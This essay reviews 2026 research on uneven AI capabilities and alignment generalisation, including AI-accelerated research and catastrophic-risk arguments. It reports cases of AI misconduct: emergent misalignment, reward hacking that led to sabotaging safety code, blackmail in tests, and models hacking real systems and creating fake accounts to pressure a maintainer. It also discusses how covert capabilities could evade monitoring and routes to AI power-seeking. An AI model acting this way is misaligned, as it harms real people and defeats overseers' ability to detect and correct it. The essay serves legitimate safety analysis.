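Training of this kind can also change what a model learns later. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, first trained models on documents describing how their developer wanted them to behave, then gave them the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents, so the examples of good conduct did not alone determine what the models learned from them. This fits Soares's claim that there is no attractor well for goals, but it also gives developers a way to influence which values a model learns.

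In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also found improvements that carried over. AI agents devised training methods that reduced each of ten specific problems, including deception and excessive flattery. The improvements extended to a benchmark the agents had not used and to long conversations designed to expose bad conduct. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This shows that developers can reuse a method on a larger model, but it does not show that a model would stay aligned as its own abilities grew.

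Later in 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update followed a series of incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions.

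The two Anthropic accounts are compatible, because a method can generalise well in an experiment and still leave gaps that appear only when millions of people use the model. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some methods carry over well to the situations they tested, but warned that their tests could not rule out harmful conduct elsewhere. Lindsey was describing how alignment training works across all the situations Claude encounters.

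### Emergent misalignment

Bad behavior can also spread unexpectedly from the training task to unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. These answers included saying that AI should enslave humans and giving dangerous advice.

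To find out why, the researchers changed one detail. The code was still flawed, but the user now asked for flawed code explicitly, for a class on computer security. The broad misbehaviour did not appear, so the code itself was not the cause. Secretly giving people dangerous code implies bad intentions, and the model seems to have learned those intentions along with the code.

Later studies found the same effect with other kinds of training. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice and encouragement to try dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity inside an affected model that corresponded to a malicious character and partly controlled the misbehaviour. They also undid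 most of the misalignment by training on a few hundred good examples.

These experiments deliberately taught bad behaviour, but ordinary training can teach it by accident. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. When the model learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive in other settings. When asked to work on a program for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

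Safety training based on conversations made this model behave well in conversations, but the model still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues later blamed the same gap for Claude's blackmail. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still cheated. As with the flawed code, the wider effect depended on what the behaviour implied about the model's character.

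A model's conduct may therefore have something like a general factor of its own. If its behaviour in many settings depends on one picture of its character, a few thousand examples can change that behaviour almost everywhere. This is bad for developers who accidentally reward cheating, but it helps explain why a small amount of good advice worked so well. A shared character offers little protection against a left turn, though, because it can be bad and the model can apply it inconsistently.

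### Safety scores that measured capability

Before these experiments, researchers had looked for links between safety and capability in benchmark scores. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, is the best-known example. They used the first principal component of models' scores on ordinary benchmarks as a measure of general capability, and compared it with the models' scores on tests that AI companies and researchers used to measure safety.

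Some safety tests mostly measured capability. Scores on ethics questions and on TruthfulQA, which covers popular myths, both correlated with general capability at roughly 0.8. Other measures, including resistance to manipulation by users and power-seeking in text-based games, correlated weakly or negatively with it. More capable models also knew more about dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons.

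Ren and colleagues warned that a company could present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety, which they called "safetywashing". The results also show that a more capable model is better at recognising the answer that people consider ethical, but this does not mean that it will act accordingly.

These correlations come from models from 2024 and earlier, and developers of more capable models may also have spent more on safety. The training experiments are better evidence because they change a model's conduct directly. They show that conduct can change a great deal without a similar change in capability.

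### Two slogans about generalisation

Beren Millidge's 2024 essay *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* argues against the popular slogan, drawn from arguments like Soares's, that capabilities generalise further than alignment. Millidge's reasons are that judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than achieving it, and that models learn a lot about human values from their original training text, long before they can act on those values.

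Both capabilities and alignment can carry over almost completely or hardly at all, so the experiments don't support either slogan as a general rule. Training on mathematics improved programming about a third to a half as much as it improved mathematics, but hardly helped with zebra puzzles. Training on advice about ethical dilemmas almost eliminated misbehaviour in fictional tests, while training on similar tests did not improve conduct in the broader audits.

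It is also hard to say which of two things generalised further, because no common unit relates a rise of 11 points in programming to a fall of 21 points in misbehaviour. A fair comparison would train the same model on a skill and a rule of conduct, then measure both in the same series of increasingly unfamiliar situations. For example, a model could be trained to manage a company's accounts and never hide its mistakes, then be tested on work in a hospital, a laboratory and a factory.

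The Claude 4 case supports a weaker version of Soares's slogan. The models could use tools well enough to carry out blackmail in tests before their safety training covered that kind of work, partly because Anthropic had trained them to use tools without yet extending its safety training to match. The gap therefore reflects the company's priorities as much as what generalises naturally. The failures were also visible in tests, so Anthropic could work on them before releasing the next models. A left turn would be more dangerous if the failures were hard to detect or the new abilities arrived too quickly for this kind of repair.

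Millidge's argument also has some support. Models learn a lot about human values early on, which may be why a few million tokens of advice changed Claude's conduct so much. But emergent misalignment shows that models also learn about bad characters, and that a small amount of narrow training can make them act like those characters instead.

To test the left turn directly, researchers would align a model, then greatly increase its abilities and check whether it still behaved well. Kutasov and colleagues trained a small Claude model on documents about its values, and the improvement in its conduct lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, that later training was itself meant to make the model less harmful. MacDiarmid and colleagues used programming tasks instead, and their model's conduct got worse once it learned to cheat. Neither model's abilities suddenly extended to many new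 fields.

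## How AI performs at AI research

A broad jump in AI's abilities seems most likely to start in AI research, because an AI that could do all of that research would speed up progress in every other field, including those where models now do badly. AI research is also a good test of whether different abilities improve together, because researchers need several kinds. They write programs, run experiments and make training faster, and a computer can check much of this work within hours. They also choose which questions to study, judge whether a surprising result is real and decide when to give up on an idea, and they may not learn for months whether they were right.

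Companies can most easily use reinforcement learning on work that a computer can check, such as programs and proofs. It is harder to use on work like choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. AI may make the checkable part of research very fast while people do the rest no faster than before, unless training on programs and proofs also improves judgement.

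### Tests of judgement

METR's November 2026 update of its time horizons added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did badly on two of them, designing new evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Accounts of the evaluation-design result differ. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but this report is second-hand, so it is better evidence that models were weak at the task than that they failed completely.

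A count of useful designs also doesn't show how close the other designs came to being useful. A good evaluation needs a question worth asking, tasks that measure the intended ability and a scoring method that models can't cheat. A design that lacks any of these may be useless to METR, so the count could stay at zero through several generations of models and then rise quickly. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' write-up describes the abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

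Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that the models were weak on open-ended tasks.

Choosing between proposals is closer to what the head of a research team does. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this by having models pick the better of two AI safety research proposals 92 times. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

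With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed every time would usually score between 40% and 60%. The best model's 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below 50% could be bad luck, so these results don't show that AI's judgement got worse between August and November. The gap between models and people is much clearer. Newer models were better at programming than their predecessors but showed no sign of better judgement.

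Even people matched TASTE's labels only about three-quarters of the time, so experts evidently disagree about which proposals are good. A model could lose marks for preferring a proposal that later turned out well.

### Two complete research projects

A real project requires all these abilities together, over days or months. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a "shadow evaluation", in which an AI agent works on a question that a human team has answered in unpublished work. The agent can't have seen the answer in training or find it online, and the human team knows the subject well enough to judge the result.

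Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing and calls to AI models. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both. To find out why, Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading records of the agents' work.

The agents proposed some ideas that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them because of tests on poor or artificial data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach. They also finished with hours left and more than half of their budget for AI calls unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

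The agents used AI tools to review their drafts, and these reviews found many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings instead of looking for better ones. The AI system as a whole could therefore identify many of its faults, but it couldn't use these reviews to produce better research.

Some of the failures had little to do with judgement. For example, the agents exceeded strict limits on the length of their papers, which a computer could have checked, so verifiability alone doesn't explain these failures. Managing a project over several days may be a separate weakness, even when an agent could easily do each step in isolation.

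This study is small. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who led the work, were already known for doubting that AI progress would become explosive. They recruited collaborators with other views, and the team still disagreed about the cause of the failures. Some blamed a lack of creativity, while others thought the agents had committed too early and couldn't make good use of feedback.

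A reader of the article commented that the experiment tested the models together with OpenClaw, the software that ran them as agents. Such software can influence how an agent budgets its time, when it stops exploring and how it uses reviews. If the software is the main problem, a better version could make existing models much more useful for research without new training. As in the five-ability model, the jump would come from supplying one missing part.

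### Delegated work at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers delegate parts of their work to coding agents. On tasks of two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46% of the time, up from 23% in March. If the log-odds of success rose by the same amount again, the rate would reach 71%.

Success rates vary widely around the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model to produce answers). If a project needed one task of each kind and the failures were independent, agents would complete it without help only about 20% of the time.

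The agents did not do consistently better on work that can be checked than on work that requires judgement. They usually failed at inference code, even though engineers can test whether it gives the right answers and measure how fast it runs. They usually succeeded at checking on a training run, which may require more interpretation because someone has to decide whether an odd pattern matters. How complicated a task is, and how much of a large existing program an agent must understand, may matter as much as whether a computer can check the result.

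Success rates on delegated work also depend on what people choose to delegate. Researchers who trust their agents more will give them harder tasks, which lowers the success rate even if the agents improve. They may also learn which tasks to keep for themselves, which raises the rate. The rise from 23% to 46% is large enough to suggest real improvement, but repeating a fixed set of tasks would measure it better.

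OpenAI also tracked how many lines of code its researchers changed, how many experiments they ran and how its models scored on its own version of the ECI. None of these alone measures how much AI speeds up research. Agents can write more code than a problem needs, and a company can run many badly chosen experiments. The models' scores are a better measure, but they also rise when the company buys more chips. Spending on agents has grown, with some researchers using up to $23,000 worth a day, as Udinmwen reports. OpenAI still describes people as central to its AI development.

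### Doubled progress at Anthropic

A company could automate much of its researchers' work without developing better models any faster, so outsiders also need to know how fast its models are improving. METR investigated this at Anthropic, which gave it access to internal training records, unreleased models' scores and interviews with staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, summarises the findings. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speedup. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

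When only public models are counted, the acceleration on Anthropic's index is about 1.7 times rather than 1.9, and the result is easier to reconcile with the view that the Mythos models were a single jump.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help competitors. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about them. This evidence may make METR's conclusion more reliable than the published figures suggest, but readers can't check it and have to trust METR's judgement.

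Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones.

Cotra explains that doubling the pace of progress would require a much larger increase in the speed of researchers' work. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms, and AI mainly speeds up the work on algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the progress and computing power still grows at the same rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

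Finding better algorithms also takes both labour and computing power, since researchers have to test their ideas. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work nine times as fast to find better algorithms three times as fast. The same assumptions give these results for other speed-ups:

| Researchers' work | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
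|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 25 times | 5 times | 3 times |

If AI caused all of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would imply that work is about 2.6 to 25 times faster. Cotra, who allows for other causes and for good ideas becoming harder to find, suggests about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12 times with internal models, though people may not judge their own speed accurately. Either figure means each researcher does ten or more days' work in a day. This is more useful than having ten times as many researchers, because large teams spend much of their time coordinating.

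### No clear acceleration at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and greater investment.

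The two companies' findings may be compatible, because AI may have greatly helped Google's researchers without clearly accelerating the results. On the assumptions in the table, AI that doubled the researchers' speed would increase overall progress by only about 20%. Such a change could easily go undetected in an index based on a few models a year.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less cautious in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Conditions may have changed since October, or he may have been using a broader definition, under which AI that helps build its successor counts as recursive self-improvement even if progress hardly speeds up.

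### Fast research despite poor judgement

If METR is right about Anthropic, AI can greatly accelerate research while still scoring badly on tests of judgement. This is possible because people can supply the judgement. Suppose AI makes a share *p* of a researcher's work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before. The researcher's overall speed-up is then

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up, also applies to research. If AI makes half of the work a hundred times as fast, the researcher works about twice as fast. For the tenfold speed-up that Cotra suggests, AI must greatly accelerate at least 90% of the work. This is plausible if choosing directions and interpreting results take a few hours a week and most of the remaining time goes on programming and experiments, but less so if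 researchers constantly make small judgements while they program.

Amdahl's law also limits how much AI can speed up research. If people must still do a tenth of the work at the old speed, research can't become more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. Judgement may become the bottleneck only when AI has taken over nearly everything else, so past acceleration doesn't show that judgement is unimportant.

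Researchers can partly avoid the limit by running many experiments instead of choosing a few carefully. With a thousand agents, a researcher can try hundreds of ideas and keep whichever scores best. This works for making a program faster, where each test takes little compute, but it works much less well for ideas that require a full-sized training run, because even a large company can afford few of those.

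### A lower level or a slower rate

Kapoor and Narayanan, with Rishi Bommasani, argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026), Todd replies that people who make this kind of argument confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check, so it will soon do as well on them as it does now on verifiable tasks.

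The gap between AI's abilities on checkable and open-ended tasks can grow in hours while staying constant in months. Suppose AI can handle 100-hour checkable tasks and one-hour open-ended tasks, and both lengths double every four months. After a year, they are 800 hours and eight hours. The gap has grown from 99 hours to 792, but open-ended work is still the same number of months behind. A growing gap in hours is therefore not evidence that open-ended abilities are improving more slowly, though a growing delay in months would be.

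Todd has found rapid progress in several fields where work seems hard to check. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, built a benchmark that compares how models and experts score over a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Models have improved steadily for three years and would match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continued. The results agree with METR's finding that models are still worse than people at such work, and they support Todd's distinction between models' level of ability and their rate of improvement.

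In March 2026, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in a benchmark of realistic legal work. By November, GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. Todd also points out that AI-written books now earn about 10% of book revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. But sales are weak evidence of ability, because books can sell for many reasons and cheap production lets publishers release far more of them.

The evidence on research taste is mixed. Todd cites a benchmark where models design experiments to improve a result, such as a model's performance after extra training for a particular task. Models with better taste need less computing power to get the same result. Scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026. But the models have a number to optimise, so the benchmark tests the part of research taste that is easiest to check. On TASTE, where models predict which proposals experts prefer, the newer models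 did no better than the older ones.

Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast. AI research depends heavily on the first two. If they improve at half the average speed, a fully automated laboratory could arrive years after AI has mastered the programming.

Todd also argues that verifiability is a matter of degree. A company can find out whether a research direction was good by pursuing it for six months, so models can still learn from the outcome, only more slowly. Skills may also carry over from tasks that are easy to check. The training experiments partly support this, since practice in mathematics improved programming considerably but hardly helped with zebra puzzles.

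Todd's most important claim is that companies may not need good judgement to get past these limits. Finding an algorithm that learns from fewer examples is probably a checkable task, because researchers can measure how well the resulting model learns. AI might find one in as little as a year, and that could make judgement much easier to train.

Kirgis and colleagues doubt that raising scores on checkable tasks can take AI this far. They expect rapid gains in narrow areas, such as making existing systems cheaper to run, but not a broad or explosive acceleration. They also warn that some bottlenecks are invisible until others disappear. For example, few people saw the importance of good practice environments for reinforcement learning before these turned out to help models reason at length. The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't show how long the next bottleneck would last. People removed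 the one in this example fairly quickly once they noticed it.

### Benchmarks and ordinary work

Naam disputes the other side of the comparison, arguing that AI is much less capable than benchmarks suggest, even at software and research. A forecast based on ECI scores gives the best models on 1 September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the real horizon inside OpenAI, which was about 12 minutes, and 177 times the one inside Google, which was about 9 minutes. These ratios are higher than the 33 and 41 that Naam found for matched models because they compare the best available models with the ones the companies used.

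Naam's figures depend heavily on the required reliability. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of tasks that take two to four hours, which is ten to twenty times as long as a 12-minute horizon. An agent with this record is unsuitable for unsupervised work, but it can still save a lot of time if a person can check its results much faster than they could do the task.

Naam's critics say that the ECI may be the wrong basis for comparison, some internal tasks may be impossible for anyone, and Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. The last objection is hard to assess because Anthropic has not published similar data. Naam considers this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress, and he wants AI companies to compete to be the most open about such measurements.

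### Data that could settle the dispute

To find out whether judgement is improving more slowly, researchers need to give several generations of models the same tests, and those tests must be large enough to detect ordinary progress. With 92 pairs of proposals, TASTE has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a real improvement from 60% to 65% could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 pairs, the margin would be about 3 points. If models took longer and longer to reach the level in judgement that they had already reached on checkable tasks, Kapoor and his co-authors would be right about the chasm, whereas a constant delay would support Todd.

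Shadow evaluations could measure the abilities that short tests miss. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat theirs with more papers, newer models and better agent software. It would also help to give outside reviewers a mix of human and AI papers without telling them which are which. If newer agents still abandoned good ideas on the first day while their programming kept improving, that would be strong evidence of a separate weakness.

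Randomised experiments can measure how much AI helps people with a given task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task was easy to check, so the pilot provides little evidence about judgement. A similar experiment could test judgement by asking participants to choose and investigate an open question. Experts would then score the results without knowing which model each participant used.

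The most useful data would come from inside AI companies. OpenAI has already measured how its researchers divide their time. If AI takes over the programming and judgement becomes the bottleneck, researchers will probably spend a growing share of their time choosing directions and interpreting results, and each new model will probably add less progress than the last. If AI's judgement is also improving, that share will probably fall eventually as researchers delegate that work too.

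The overall pace of progress would be harder to interpret. Cotra warns that acceleration could compound very quickly. If progress at Anthropic instead stayed at twice its old pace, the reason could be the AI agents' poor judgement or a shortage of computing power for experiments. Outsiders could tell which only if Anthropic published how long its researchers wait for experiments to run and how often they overrule their agents' choices.

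## What uneven capability changes in catastrophic risk

Poor judgement still keeps AI agents from running research projects without people. It might also keep them from causing the worst disasters by themselves, because taking control of a company or a country probably requires at least as much judgement as running a laboratory. But an AI doesn't need good judgement to break into a computer, and bad judgement could make it more reckless once it gets in.

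### Reasons for reassurance

An AI that tried to take power would need to obtain computers and money, persuade or deceive people, stay hidden and recover when its plans failed. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that a very uneven system might need people to do the parts it couldn't. Those people would have a chance to notice what it was doing and refuse to help.

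Uneven progress can also give people time to prepare. If an AI learned to attack computers two years before it learned to hide its attacks, companies could catch the early attacks and improve their defences before a stealthier system arrived. A sudden jump in every field at once would not give them that time.

Toner thinks lasting unevenness is a good sign for AI control, which means using other AI systems and restrictions to contain a model that may be misaligned. Toner also expects teams of people and AI to remain useful for a long time. People would then stay involved in important decisions, though they might rely heavily on AI advice.

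Companies have already learned from some early failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents.

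However, one of the four incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Models kept improving for about seven months before anyone could learn from the January incident.

The chance that an AI eventually causes harm can depend heavily on how often its attempts are detected. Suppose an AI keeps trying to do something harmful, and each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of alerting people, who then stop it. The chance that it ever succeeds is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%. If each attempt has only a 0.1% chance of alerting people, the chance that it ever succeeds rises to about 91%, even though the AI is no better at the harmful task.

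### Why the gaps may last

Toner thinks AI may stay uneven for several reasons. Companies can't easily train models on work that is hard to check. Some work also depends on information that is hard to give a model. A programmer can paste a whole program into a prompt, but a university's finance officer has to deal with awkward websites, out-of-date documents and colleagues who can grant exceptions. AI is harder to use where opponents try to trick it, as in military work, than in a research group where everyone wants it to succeed. And some work is physical or draws on years of physical experience, such as building laboratory equipment by trial and error.

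None of this leads Toner to expect slow or harmless progress. AI could still surpass people at almost everything in the long run and be very disruptive before then. Toner argues that the order in which abilities arrive affects who gains power, who loses it and who can respond. Others expect AI to fix its own weaknesses once it can do AI research, and Toner accepts that they may be right.

The reasons AI struggles with many ordinary jobs apply less to hacking. An attacker can tell immediately whether a break-in worked, all the work happens on computers, and a model can explore a network to find the information it lacks. Hacking meets only one of Toner's criteria for a hard case, the presence of opponents. We should therefore expect AI to become dangerous at hacking while it is still bad at many office jobs. Making a biological weapon would probably be harder for AI to do alone, because it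 also requires laboratory work.

### A single dangerous ability

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

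The institute later replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Its ability to recognise harm did not reliably affect what it did.

Morris and colleagues call a related danger the "Golem Problem", after the legendary clay servant that follows orders without understanding them. A system could be superhuman at programming but lack the common sense to foresee the consequences of its actions. That weakness would prevent it from running a country, but could make an accident more likely.

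One dangerous ability could easily improve a lot without much change in a general score. If a model's success rate at hacking rose from 10% to 90% and nothing else changed, a plain average of 59 tests, one of them on hacking, would rise by only 1.4 points. Hacking tends to improve along with programming, as Moonshot's experiment suggested, so the average would usually rise by more. But the average would not show which ability had caused the rise.

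AI may also speed up building new systems more than it speeds up checking whether they are safe. On TASTE, newer models were no better than older ones at choosing between safety proposals. Suppose a company devises one new training method a month, and its safety team needs two weeks to check each one. If AI helps the company devise ten a month but doesn't speed up checking, the team can properly check only two of them.

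Some safety work is easy to measure, and AI agents have already reduced specific faults in AI models, such as excessive flattery. Toner argues that if progress is uneven, people should work hard now to make AI good at safety research and at defending against cyberattacks and disease, rather than wait for general progress to bring these abilities.

Many of the gaps that make AI safer also make it less useful, so companies try to remove them. Better memory would help an AI finish a month-long project for a customer, but also pursue a hidden plan for that long. In the five-ability model, adding memory alone made 16 of the 31 jobs possible. If some of the jobs that require a missing ability are dangerous, a product improvement that adds the ability could make them possible all at once.

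### Whether a lead in a few abilities is enough

*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* argues that unevenness makes little difference to the ultimate danger. Size also has several dimensions, such as height, weight and volume, yet machines can still be larger than people. Chimpanzees may beat people at a few mental tasks, but they survive only because people let them. An AI far enough ahead of people in the ability to reshape the world would not need to be better at everything to be dangerous.

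This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that AI can't be dangerous because intelligence has many dimensions. But reshaping the world takes more than one ability. If a plan needs both hacking and long-term planning, and the AI succeeds at hacking 90% of the time and at long-term planning 5% of the time, the plan works 4.5% of the time. Improving the hacking rate to 99.9% would raise that only to about 5%, so even a huge lead in hacking would hardly help.

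The comparison with chimpanzees also leaves out organised opposition. Chimpanzees can't study human weaknesses and plan around them, but people could do this to an AI, with help from other AI systems. The AI would need a lead over people who have those systems, and would need to keep it while they looked for its weaknesses.

A commenter on the essay argues that any system, however advanced, will keep doing some things that look stupid and are bad for it. It may learn to avoid them, much as people who see badly in the dark turn on the lights. But a system that attempts something very large will run into some tasks it does badly. The commenter thinks AI could still cause human extinction, but in a stranger way than most stories suggest.

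An AI could also get around its weaknesses by paying people, deceiving them or using other programs. It needs only one workable plan, so a weakness that blocks one plan offers little protection if another plan doesn't need that ability. The essay's conclusion is therefore correct only for a lead in which the AI is good enough at everything required for at least one route to power, apart from what it can get people or other programs to do.

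The essay also concludes that it matters little whether AI overtakes people suddenly or gradually, though it grants that a gradual change might give people more chances to intervene. This seems to understate the importance of timing. Companies already justify using powerful models partly by arguing that the models can't yet do certain things, and that argument no longer holds once the models can do them.

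### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The report covered models up to 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic used only internally. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

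Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but did neither.

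The risk report lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, copying itself to outside computers or undermining decisions in a major government. Anthropic treats the risk from each kind of misalignment as the product of how likely it is to exist, how much harm it would do if nobody intervened, and how likely people are to fail to stop it.

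Suppose the models lack one ability, which is to carry out a long plan without attracting attention. Here are invented figures for the risk before and after they gain it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is misaligned | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of catastrophe if nobody intervenes | 1% | 30% |
| Chance that people fail to stop it | 10% | 50% |
| Overall risk | 0.05% | 7.5% |

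The risk rises 150-fold, although the model is no more likely to be misaligned than before. The change in the second figure alone would raise the risk 30-fold. The change in the third raises it a further fivefold, because a model that can act without attracting attention is also harder to stop. Safeguards are less independent than they look if they all rely on the model lacking the same ability.

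Such an ability, when it appears, can also weaken evidence that developers have already collected. Anthropic's most important claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around monitoring on purpose. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and tests would detect misalignment 95% of the time if the model couldn't hide it. If the tests find nothing, the chance of misalignment falls to about 1%. But if the model can hide well enough that the tests would detect misalignment only 20% of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to about 17%.

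METR's earlier reviews also relied on what models couldn't do. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) agreed, partly because of Claude Opus 4's limited abilities, that the risk from the model was very low. METR (May 2026) then reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, because evidence beyond Anthropic's own showed that the model could not do research in important fields. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, which included a small staff survey where the company counted a missing answer as a "no".

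This kind of reassurance has become weaker. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, says that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

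Outside reviews can also be out of date when they appear. METR published its October review 97 days after the last date Anthropic's report covered. Time horizons grow about 1.8-fold in that time if they double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimated. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on risk even a few months ahead, because AI that improves itself could suddenly become much more powerful. Anthropic's report also lists among its limitations that abilities and behaviour can change suddenly as models get larger.

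A safety argument that relies on a model lacking some ability can still be sound, and it may be the best one available while alignment methods are unreliable. But the developer should name the missing ability, say how it would detect that ability if it emerged, and prepare other safeguards in advance. It should also check whether those safeguards would work against a model that had the ability.

### Profiles and the jaggedness index

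Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose that developers publish a "jaggedness profile" for each model. The profile compares the model with people on each task, using the formula

z = (model's score − human average)/human standard deviation

A z of 0 means the model matches the average person, and a z of 1 means it is one standard deviation better. Morris and colleagues suggest limiting z to between −3 and 3 so that extreme results don't dominate the profile.

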